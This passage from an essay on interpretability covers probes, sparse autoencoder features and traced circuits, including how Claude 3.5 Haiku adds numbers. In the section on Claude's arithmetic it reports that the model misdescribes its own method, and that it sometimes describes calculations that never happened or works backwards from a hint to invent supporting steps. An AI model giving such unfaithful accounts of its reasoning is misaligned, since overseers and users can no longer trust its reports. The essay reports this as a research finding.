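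### Memorising the labels

A probe is trained, so its accuracy depends partly on what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They used probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "ran" might be number 17 in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's label.

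They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels. But the large network does almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo had learned any grammar. Hewitt and Liang point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the hidden states preserve the original text.

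Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe, rather than the model, supplied the information. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite. A probe has to identify a word before it can apply the word's random label, and it gets the word's identity from the hidden state, so some of its success on random labels comes from the model.

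With 50 labels and 4,096 weights, the Bank of England probe could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones. However, memorising helped Hewitt and Liang's probes because most of the test words had also appeared in training. No test county appears in the training data here, so a probe that had memorised random county labels would score about zero. Testing on new states therefore already provides most of the check that a control task would.

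A control also rules out only the shortcut that its designers had in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes on hidden states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among hidden states at the same position, and probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 cases. The mortgage probe may learn from its labels that poor counties have more overdue mortgages, and then use the hidden state only to tell which counties are poor. Random labels can't test for this, because they have no relationship to poverty or to anything else about the counties.

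### Usable to one reader and not to another

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the reader. Under this definition, the information a probe gets from a hidden state depends on both the hidden state and the probe. The paper's example is an encrypted message intercepted from an enemy. In standard information theory, the message reveals as much about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, since unlimited computation would turn one into the other, but it reveals nothing to someone who can't break the cipher.

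Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader is able to use. Each method f looks at some evidence x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best method in the set:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Usable information is the amount by which the evidence reduces that uncertainty, where ∅ means no evidence:

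I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A county has high arrears if the two numbers are the same and low arrears if they differ. Without the hidden state, the best prediction gives each outcome a probability of one half, which leaves −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit of uncertainty.

A reader who can multiply the two numbers gets +1 for every high county and −1 for every low one. That leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, so this reader has 1 bit of usable information. Another reader can only use a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers. Any weight on the first number that helps with one high county hurts equally with the other, and the same is true of the second number. The best linear probe therefore gives both numbers zero weight and predicts a probability of one half for every county, so the usable information is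 0 bits. Adding the product to the hidden state as a third number gives the linear reader the full 1 bit too, although the product contains no information beyond the first two numbers.

Neural networks do this on a large scale. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports on a model that takes both images and text, and on how well linear probes can read the slant of a textured surface from its hidden states. The measure is R², the share of the variation that a probe explains. In the numbers that enter the first layer, R² was 0.03. After that layer it was over 0.99. The picture had contained the slant all along, but one layer of computation made it available to a linear reader. (R² is itself a measure of usable information. Xu and colleagues show that for a reader limited to linear regression, the two are the same up to a constant.)

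A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of knowledge. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. If a probe's original score was no better than the scores from shuffled answers, the paper treated this as a limit of the probe, not as proof that the information was missing. Human experts who study a model's internals have a different V, which includes years of background knowledge that no linear probe has.

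The definition assumes the reader already has the best method in V, but a real reader has to find it, usually from labelled examples. In the two-number county, someone who can multiply but has never seen a county's arrears would not know to multiply.

### What the labels contribute

The labels used to train the mortgage probe might help it find an estimate of arrears that the model holds internally but doesn't write down. Or the probe might learn from the labels how arrears depend on wealth, region and so on, in which case the model supplies only those general facts.

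A comparison by Buckmann and colleagues helps to distinguish the two accounts. They trained some probes on a prompt with only a name and a year, such as "Orange County, California in 2019". Nothing in that prompt would lead the model to compute anything about mortgages. For firms, these probes did as well on most statistics as probes trained on the full sentence, which fits the second account. For regions, the full sentence worked better, so naming the statistic must have brought something relevant into the hidden state. The gain from the model's own written answers also supports the first account, since nobody supplied a true value of the target. I don't expect either account to be right for every statistic.

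For a person with a practical problem, it matters more what the hidden states add to what they already have. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the matching formula, in which B is the information the reader starts with:

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X)

A second experiment at the Bank comes close to measuring this. The researchers deleted values from their tables and used standard statistical methods to estimate them from the remaining columns. They then repeated this with 25 extra columns summarising the model's hidden state for each place. In the US counties data, the extra columns cut the average error by 14%, a real gain but much smaller than one would expect from the contrast between 0.68 and 0.03 for county businesses. The tables' original columns already contain much of the information that the probe reads from the model.

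As in *Inside-Out*, the researchers didn't fine-tune the model on the labels the probe received. They gave it at most five examples in a prompt, which worked less well on average than the plain sentence. They also took one number from each answer, although *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) points out that a model's output is a range of numbers with different probabilities. Averaging many samples might smooth out some of the repeated values.

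Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, did compare probes with fine-tuning, on a simpler task. They asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The written answers were right 57% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes averaged 96%. Fine-tuning on the task raised the written answers to 92%, closing nearly nine tenths of the gap. Anyone with labels and the means to train the model could therefore get most of the apparently hidden knowledge from its written answers. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, got 94% without fine-tuning on the task.

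Fine-tuning might close less of the gap for county arrears, though, because estimating them depends on what a model has stored, whereas comparing two numbers in a prompt is a calculation. Until someone tries it, the 16 points are an advantage over asking a model without that training.

Yuchi and colleagues also found that a probe performs much worse on a number format missing from its labelled training examples. A probe for the size of a number explained over 99% of the variation when trained on both ordinary and scientific notation. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals explained 56% when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on ordinary numerals.

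### Matching points in pictures

Some readouts have no weights to train, so they can't have learned the task from labels. The clearest cases come from vision-language models. In these, a vision encoder turns a picture into hidden states, and a language model then answers questions about it. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared these models' answers with direct readouts from their encoders on tasks like judging depth and matching points between two pictures. The encoder readouts did well, while the full models' answers were close to chance. The visual information was still readable throughout the model, but the language model failed to use it.

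Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, repeated the matching task on newer models. The task is to find which of four marked points in a second picture corresponds to a given point on an object in the first. The readout picks the point whose hidden states are most similar to those at the given point. The reader supplies the points and the assumption that matching parts have similar hidden states. The published scores are for whichever layer did best, so a reader would also need a few labelled pairs to choose a layer.

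For parts with a common name, such as a bicycle pedal, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model chose correctly 65.3% of the time when it reasoned step by step, and the readout scored 68.6%. For parts without a common name, such as the place where the handlebars meet the stem, the figures were 47.9% and 61.6%. With random squiggles, the model's direct answers were right 57.1% of the time and the readout 86.1%. Reasoning lowered the model's accuracy to 37.7% because it described the squiggles in words that didn't fit them.

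These gaps are hard to attribute to the labels, and they are widest for things that have no name. Training the model narrows them. Shahgir and colleagues improved the answers by teaching models made-up names for the squiggles, and improved them further by fine-tuning on the matching task. *Hidden in plain sight* also found that fine-tuning the language model helped most, while tuning the prompt helped only a little. But fine-tuning needs many labelled pairs of pictures and the similarity readout needs very few, so a reader with few labels may do better reading the hidden states than training the model to answer.

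## What features and directions tell a reader

A researcher has to choose what a probe will estimate, such as overdue mortgages, before training it. A sparse autoencoder can be trained without that choice, so it could show a reader something they would not have thought to ask about.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list z with one number per feature. This list is usually much longer than x, but nearly all of its numbers are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, write one common version as:

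z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to make the rebuilt state x̂ as close to x as possible. Another version leaves out TopK and discourages large lists of active features with a penalty. Training then minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z|

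The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second adds up the activations of all the features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4), and the decoder has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the state exactly as 3A + 4B, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5C, with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours giving common patterns their own directions. If texts about kilns often produce hidden states along C, then C becomes a feature for kilns. Features are often meaningful, even though the training objective doesn't refer to meaning, because a large collection of text covers many concepts while any one passage involves only a few.

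A reader who already has a concept in mind can find a direction for it more cheaply, by subtracting one average hidden state from another:

w = mean(h, texts with the concept) − mean(h, texts without it)

The score h · w then works like a probe's score. This method, called difference in means, also needs labelled texts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. Someone still has to work out what each probe detects.

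### Naming a feature

After training, features have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and gather passages that activate the feature strongly, along with others that activate it weakly or not at all. They ask a language model to describe what the strongly activating passages have in common. To test the description, they give a language model only that description and ask it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

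*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a fairly strict version of this test. One model writes a one-sentence description of the feature based on up to ten of the passages that activate it most strongly, plus five from each quarter of its activation range. A model from a different developer then judges up to 50 passages that activate the feature, 50 random ones that don't, and up to 50 harder ones that activate a similar feature instead. The harder passages matter because the description "pottery" would pass a test against random text even if the feature responded only to glazes.

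### A topic, a strength and some examples

Peng and colleagues list a feature labeled "Byzantine Empire". It is active on an English sentence about clashes between the Blues and the Greens in Constantinople and on French and Spanish phrases about the Eastern Empire, so it evidently responds to the subject and not to a particular word. This is a real finding about the model, but it contains no Byzantine history. The reader can learn a little history from the example sentences, which came from the text collection, but would learn far more by asking the model about Byzantium.

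The potter from the first section would be in the same position. Suppose a feature labelled "kiln firing" has an activation of 8.2 on some hidden state. This gives the potter a topic, a strength and a few passages about kilns. The 8.2 measures only how strongly the pattern is present, not a temperature or a number of hours. Features labelled "copper" and "slow cooling" may be active too, but the decoder adds features together, so they have no order. The list doesn't show when to start the slow cooling, how much copper to use, or whether the recipe still works in a kiln with less oxygen. Some features respond to numbers, but often coarsely. Another label, for example, is "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range".

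On the five-grade scale, a feature of this kind only detects a topic. Unlike a list of labels, a circuit can sometimes also show the order of steps.

The same limits apply to dangerous topics. Peng and colleagues' examples also include "Dangers of Bleach and Ammonia", a well-known household hazard. A model could learn to recognise this topic from warning labels and newspaper stories alone, because doing so helps it predict the next word of a warning. A feature for a more dangerous subject would likewise show only that the model distinguishes that subject from others, not that it has stored a working method with the right amounts, order and conditions. Instructions for making something and a news report about someone's arrest for making it may well activate the same feature. To find out whether a model knows a method, an evaluator has to test for the method itself.

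### After the 2024 catalogue

In 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a tiny one-layer language model and found features for things such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The best-known feature it found was for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic used to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge whatever the user asked about.

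Later work gives reasons not to treat this catalogue as an inventory of the concepts in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data built from known features. In the conference version of the paper, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A sparse autoencoder can therefore rebuild hidden states fairly well from the wrong features. Real models may be easier or harder than the artificial data, and nobody can check directly because nobody has a list of a real model's true features.

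The catalogue also depends partly on chance. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that some features reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, while others don't. The unstable features more often concern spelling. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures are 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Given only the descriptions, a language model could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording of a label is therefore a rough guide to whether the feature would reappear. But the absence of a feature is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, so readers can't use a catalogue to certify that a model is free of dangerous knowledge.

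### Finding a pattern that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs. They think the method is much better suited to discovering unknown concepts. By "unknown" they mean only that the researcher could not have said beforehand which concept would answer their question. For example, a newspaper editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts which headlines people click on.

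Their main example is HypotheSAEs, which a team with some of the same members introduced earlier that year in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). That team tested it on headlines from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers one of several headlines for the same story. The task was to find what made one headline in a pair get a higher click rate than the other.

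The researchers trained a small sparse autoencoder, with about a thousand features, on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a whole text. A regression then picked the 20 features that best predicted clicks, and GPT-4o described each one. Every description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. GPT-4o-mini then marked which of about 4,400 unseen examples fitted each description, and another regression tested whether the descriptions still predicted clicks. Because this test uses the descriptions and not the features, it can expose a bad description.

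The team repeated the experiment on restaurant reviews labeled with star ratings and US Congress speeches labeled with the speaker's party. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods, each also producing 20 hypotheses per dataset. To allow for testing 20 hypotheses at once, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0025. The times and costs are for the speeches.

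| Method | Source of the hypotheses | Significant, out of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Features that predict the outcome | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Neurons trained to predict the outcome | 24 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Groups of similar texts | 23 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model shown labelled examples | 20 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

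HypoGeniC comes closest to simply asking a model what predicts clicks, but it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A current model that can consider many more examples at once might do considerably better. The comparison shows that features were a productive source of hypotheses in early 2025 and took little compute, but it doesn't establish that they would beat the best answer elicited from a model today.

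Some of the findings from HypotheSAEs were new. An earlier study identified 300 short phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of them still helped predict party after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. The phrase "oil companies" is more common in Democratic speeches, but it doesn't show whether the speaker approves of the companies. The corresponding hypothesis is that the speech "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

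The individual effects are modest. Mentioning being surprised, shocked or unprepared raised a headline's chance of winning by about 16 percentage points, and asking the reader a question lowered it by 12. The surprise hypothesis alone had an AUROC of only 0.56, and all 20 hypotheses together reached 0.69. An editor could reasonably use these findings when drafting headlines, but an editor who relied on them to choose between two headlines would often choose the wrong one.

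HypotheSAEs used the model to describe the texts and Upworthy's records to find which descriptions were related to clicks. With Olah's microscope, people would read that relationship from the model itself. HypotheSAEs is therefore strong evidence that features can help people learn from a dataset, but weaker evidence that a model contains findings it can't put into words.

Peng and colleagues cite a similar case in biology. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models of proteins and found features that predict how well a protein withstands heat. These features suggest hypotheses about how structure affects function, which biologists still have to test.

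Other researchers have extended the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for other variables when selecting features. This matters if, for example, long reviews get lower ratings and a feature only tracks length. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing large numbers of such features in economic research. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different AI models and finds habits such as closing with a polite offer of further help. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses features to find signs that an AI wrote a text. In each case, the reader learns which known descriptions fit a set of texts and can check them against the texts.

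### Where simpler methods do better

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods at detecting a concept and at steering a model towards it. They sampled 500 concepts for each test from published labels of features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. To test detection, they had GPT-4o-mini write texts that expressed each concept and misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

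To test steering, the researchers changed the model's hidden states while it answered ordinary instructions. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating makes it low.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
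| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The steering scores have little bearing on what a person can learn from a model. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it is hardly surprising that telling one to mention the Golden Gate Bridge works better than changing its hidden states. Making a model talk about the bridge through its features doesn't teach a person anything about bridges, and a feature may be informative even if steering with it fails.

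A reader who relied on the published labels for a sparse autoencoder's features would detect concepts much less reliably than one who trained a probe or asked a language model whether the concept was present. The labels seem to cause most of this shortfall. When Wu and colleagues instead used 144 labelled examples to choose a feature from the same autoencoder, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They partly blame the published labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But even the feature chosen with examples was only about as good as counting words, which requires no access to the model.

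Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and took little compute to run, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This result matters to a company monitoring its users for a danger it has already identified, but the team didn't test whether features can teach a person something new.

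In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used features did no better overall than ones that used the hidden states directly, even when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Peng and colleagues point out that reconstructing a hidden state from its features loses information, which a probe on the original can still use. But a person can't read thousands of raw numbers, so a labelled feature may give a human reader more of what Xu and colleagues call usable information, even if it contains less information in total.

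Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at finding faulty data and misleading correlations, where sparse autoencoders had at first looked promising. A researcher may not know about these problems in advance, so this result is harder to reconcile with Peng's distinction. Features may not have an advantage even when the concept is unknown, and each new use needs a comparison with a simpler method.

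### Whether the labels are accurate enough to act on

HypotheSAEs comes with a formula for how much a bad label can cost. Let S(feature) be the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that don't, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Let S(label) be the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. Movva and colleagues prove that

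S(label) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m) / q

The value m is the lower of two shares: the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. The value q is the lower of the share of all texts that don't fit the description and the share of all texts that don't activate the feature. Because most features are rarely active, q is usually close to 1.

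Suppose a feature separates successful from unsuccessful headlines by 0.30, m is 0.85 and q is 0.95. The loss is then at most 0.15 / 0.95, or about 0.16, so the label must separate them by at least 0.14. If m falls to 0.65, the loss could be as high as 0.37, which is more than 0.30, so the label is no longer guaranteed to separate them. It might still do so, but the reader has to test it.

Recent studies suggest that many labels need such a test. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that people had labelled by hand after looking at the full pattern of activations. They used only 235 different labels, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". The paper estimates that knowing only a feature's label leaves a reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. Two features with the same label may respond to different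 texts, so the label is often too vague to predict what either will do.

A label can also seem accurate but have unexplained exceptions. *DECODE* (2026) discusses a known problem called feature absorption, in which a feature follows a concept except in arbitrary cases where another feature is active instead. A feature called "pottery" might be active on every passage about pots except those about teapots. Tests that examine one feature at a time miss this. A researcher who used the feature to count texts about pottery would unknowingly leave out the ones about teapots.

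Predicting when a feature is active doesn't explain its effect on the model's output either. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an AI agent revises descriptions of features over several rounds of testing. The revised descriptions predicted activation best in the model's earliest layer, where they scored 0.960. But the initial descriptions of output effects scored only 0.230 in that layer, compared with 0.468 much deeper in the model. Revision raised both output scores to nearly 0.7. Descriptions can therefore improve a good deal with revision, although one that is accurate in one respect may still mislead in another.

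Whether a label is good enough to act on depends largely on how much harm a wrong one would do. A wrong hypothesis about headlines does little harm, because a language model can check it against thousands of examples for about a dollar. A potter has to fire a kiln to test a hypothesis about cooling rates, and may ruin the pots.

Jørgensen and Hansen obtained more reliable labels by using tags chosen by people instead of descriptions written by a language model. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They then used the features to steer Gemma 2. On several forums the results were about as good as AxBench's published score for LoRA, though worse than prompting. They also treat steering as a test of the label, because if increasing a feature labelled "baseball" makes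 the model write about baseball, the match is unlikely to be an accident of the forum posts.

Readers have better reason to trust the labels this method produces, but it cannot find a concept that nobody has named, because it only assigns tags that people have already thought of. Jørgensen and Hansen also ignored any tag with fewer than 50 uses.

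## When a traced circuit yields a procedure

A circuit shows which components feed into which, so it has an order that a list of active features lacks. In a few cases, researchers have traced a circuit completely enough to write out the steps a network takes to reach its answer. Such a procedure is the fourth of the five grades. The clearest case is a very small network that can do only one task.

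### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind today's language models, to take two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113.

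There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised those answers but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers can't explain this jump, so the network must have learned a general rule.

The rule turned out to be trigonometric. The network turns each number n into an angle w · n, where w = 2πk / 113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of the angle, and adds a and b by adding their angles:

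cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1, its highest possible value, when c is the right answer.

If a = 70 and b = 60, the sum is 130, so the right answer modulo 113 is 17. At frequency 14, each step of 1 is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring whole turns, 70 lies at 242.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.468 and a sine of −0.884, and 60 lies at 156.1 degrees, with a cosine of −0.914 and a sine of 0.405. The first identity gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405), or about 0.79, and the second gives about 0.62. Those are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 lies on this circle.

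One circle isn't enough, because 25 lies only three degrees from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. The table shows the scores for some candidates with all five frequencies weighted equally, although their weights in the trained network differ somewhat.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
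|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so 17 wins easily.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The matrix that turns its last neurons into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, which explained 95% of the variation in those scores and gave a lower error on unseen questions than the network did. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

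Anyone with a table of sines could carry out this procedure by hand, though subtracting 113 from 130 is much quicker. The network can output only numbers, so it gives no stated answer to compare with the procedure. The result is valuable because it proves that people can recover a complete and general procedure from weights.

### Other circuits for the same sum

A recovered procedure may be only one of several that work. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that also arranges the numbers around a circle, but finds the midpoint between a and b and answers with the label on the slice of the circle that contains it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how researchers kept finding different circuits for this task when they changed the architecture or the training settings, and looks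 for a single, more abstract algorithm behind them. The trigonometric method does recur in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports finding it in an image-generating network that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

Modular multiplication was harder to explain because the networks' weights seemed to use every frequency, which researchers took as a sign of a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses the weights with a transform suited to multiplication, and only a few frequencies remain. The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does.

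Arithmetic on a seven-hour clock shows how multiplication can be done by addition. The successive powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1 when divided by 7. In this list, 2 is second and 6 is third, so their product is fifth, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5.

The weights contained this procedure all along, but it was usable information, in Xu and colleagues' sense, only to a reader who knew which transform to try. A failed search for a procedure, like a failed probe, is weak evidence that the network has none.

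### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model can add numbers and also explain how to add them, so researchers can compare the method found in its internals with the method it states. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement network with 30 million features to imitate part of the model, then drew a separate graph for each prompt showing how features influenced one another and the output. Because the graphs describe the replacement network, they tested them by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

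For 36 + 59, the graph contains parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit from a memorised table of single-digit sums. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach, although the graph for that conversation still showed the parallel paths.

| | Traced in the model | Stated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The sum is somewhere near 92 | Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 |
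| | 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 | Keep the 5 and carry the 1 |
| | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 | Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| What a person needs | An estimate that is off by less than 5 | Single-digit addition |

Claude's stated answer misdescribes how the model adds, but it is the better method for a person learning addition. It works for numbers of any length, and every step is easy. The traced method works only if the estimate is good, and a person who can't yet add has no obvious way to make one. For someone who can add, the traced method suggests a handy way to check a sum.

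Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, while training separately shapes the circuits that do the arithmetic. Claude's explanation is useful because people already know how to explain addition. If a model became good at something that nobody can explain, it would have no explanations to imitate, and its circuits might then be a better source of knowledge than its answers, though addition can't test this.

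The circuit did reveal something about the model that its answer left out. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, so the year had to be 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. This helps us understand Claude, but someone who only wants to add numbers doesn't need it.

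In a medical example, the circuit and the stated answer agreed. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances. The graph passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. Claude's original reply also named preeclampsia and explained why visual disturbances would be a warning sign. A doctor would learn more from that explanation than from the graph, which mainly adds evidence that preeclampsia led Claude to its suggestion.

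Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked for the cosine of a large number, sometimes described a calculation that left no trace in its internals. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. Its written steps might still be sound, but a reader would have good reason to redo the calculation.

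### Thousands of rough rules

Other language models also do arithmetic without following a single method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, mainly Llama-3-8B. They gave it prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose, they counted the component as important. They then kept only the important components and set the others to their average activity. This circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where averaging every component scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

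The circuit needed only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One, for example, is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. No single rule is enough to produce the answer, but several can narrow it down together. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results from 140 to 160, and a third favours results that end in 8, only 158 satisfies all three.

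Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule, although any overlap above 60% counted as a match. Each operation also has many neurons of its own. A complete written account of how Llama subtracts would therefore contain thousands of approximate rules, too many for a person to learn subtraction from. The study also covered only small whole numbers and problems that the models answered correctly.

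The trigonometric network probably learned a neater method because it trained on one task for a very long time, with a penalty on large weights. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without such a penalty. A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. Other researchers have found wave-like patterns in language models fine-tuned on addition, but Nikankin and colleagues consider these patterns one part of a more complicated mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues used a different method to trace Claude's mixture of rough estimates and exact last digits, which looks much like the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

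### The cost of tracing a circuit

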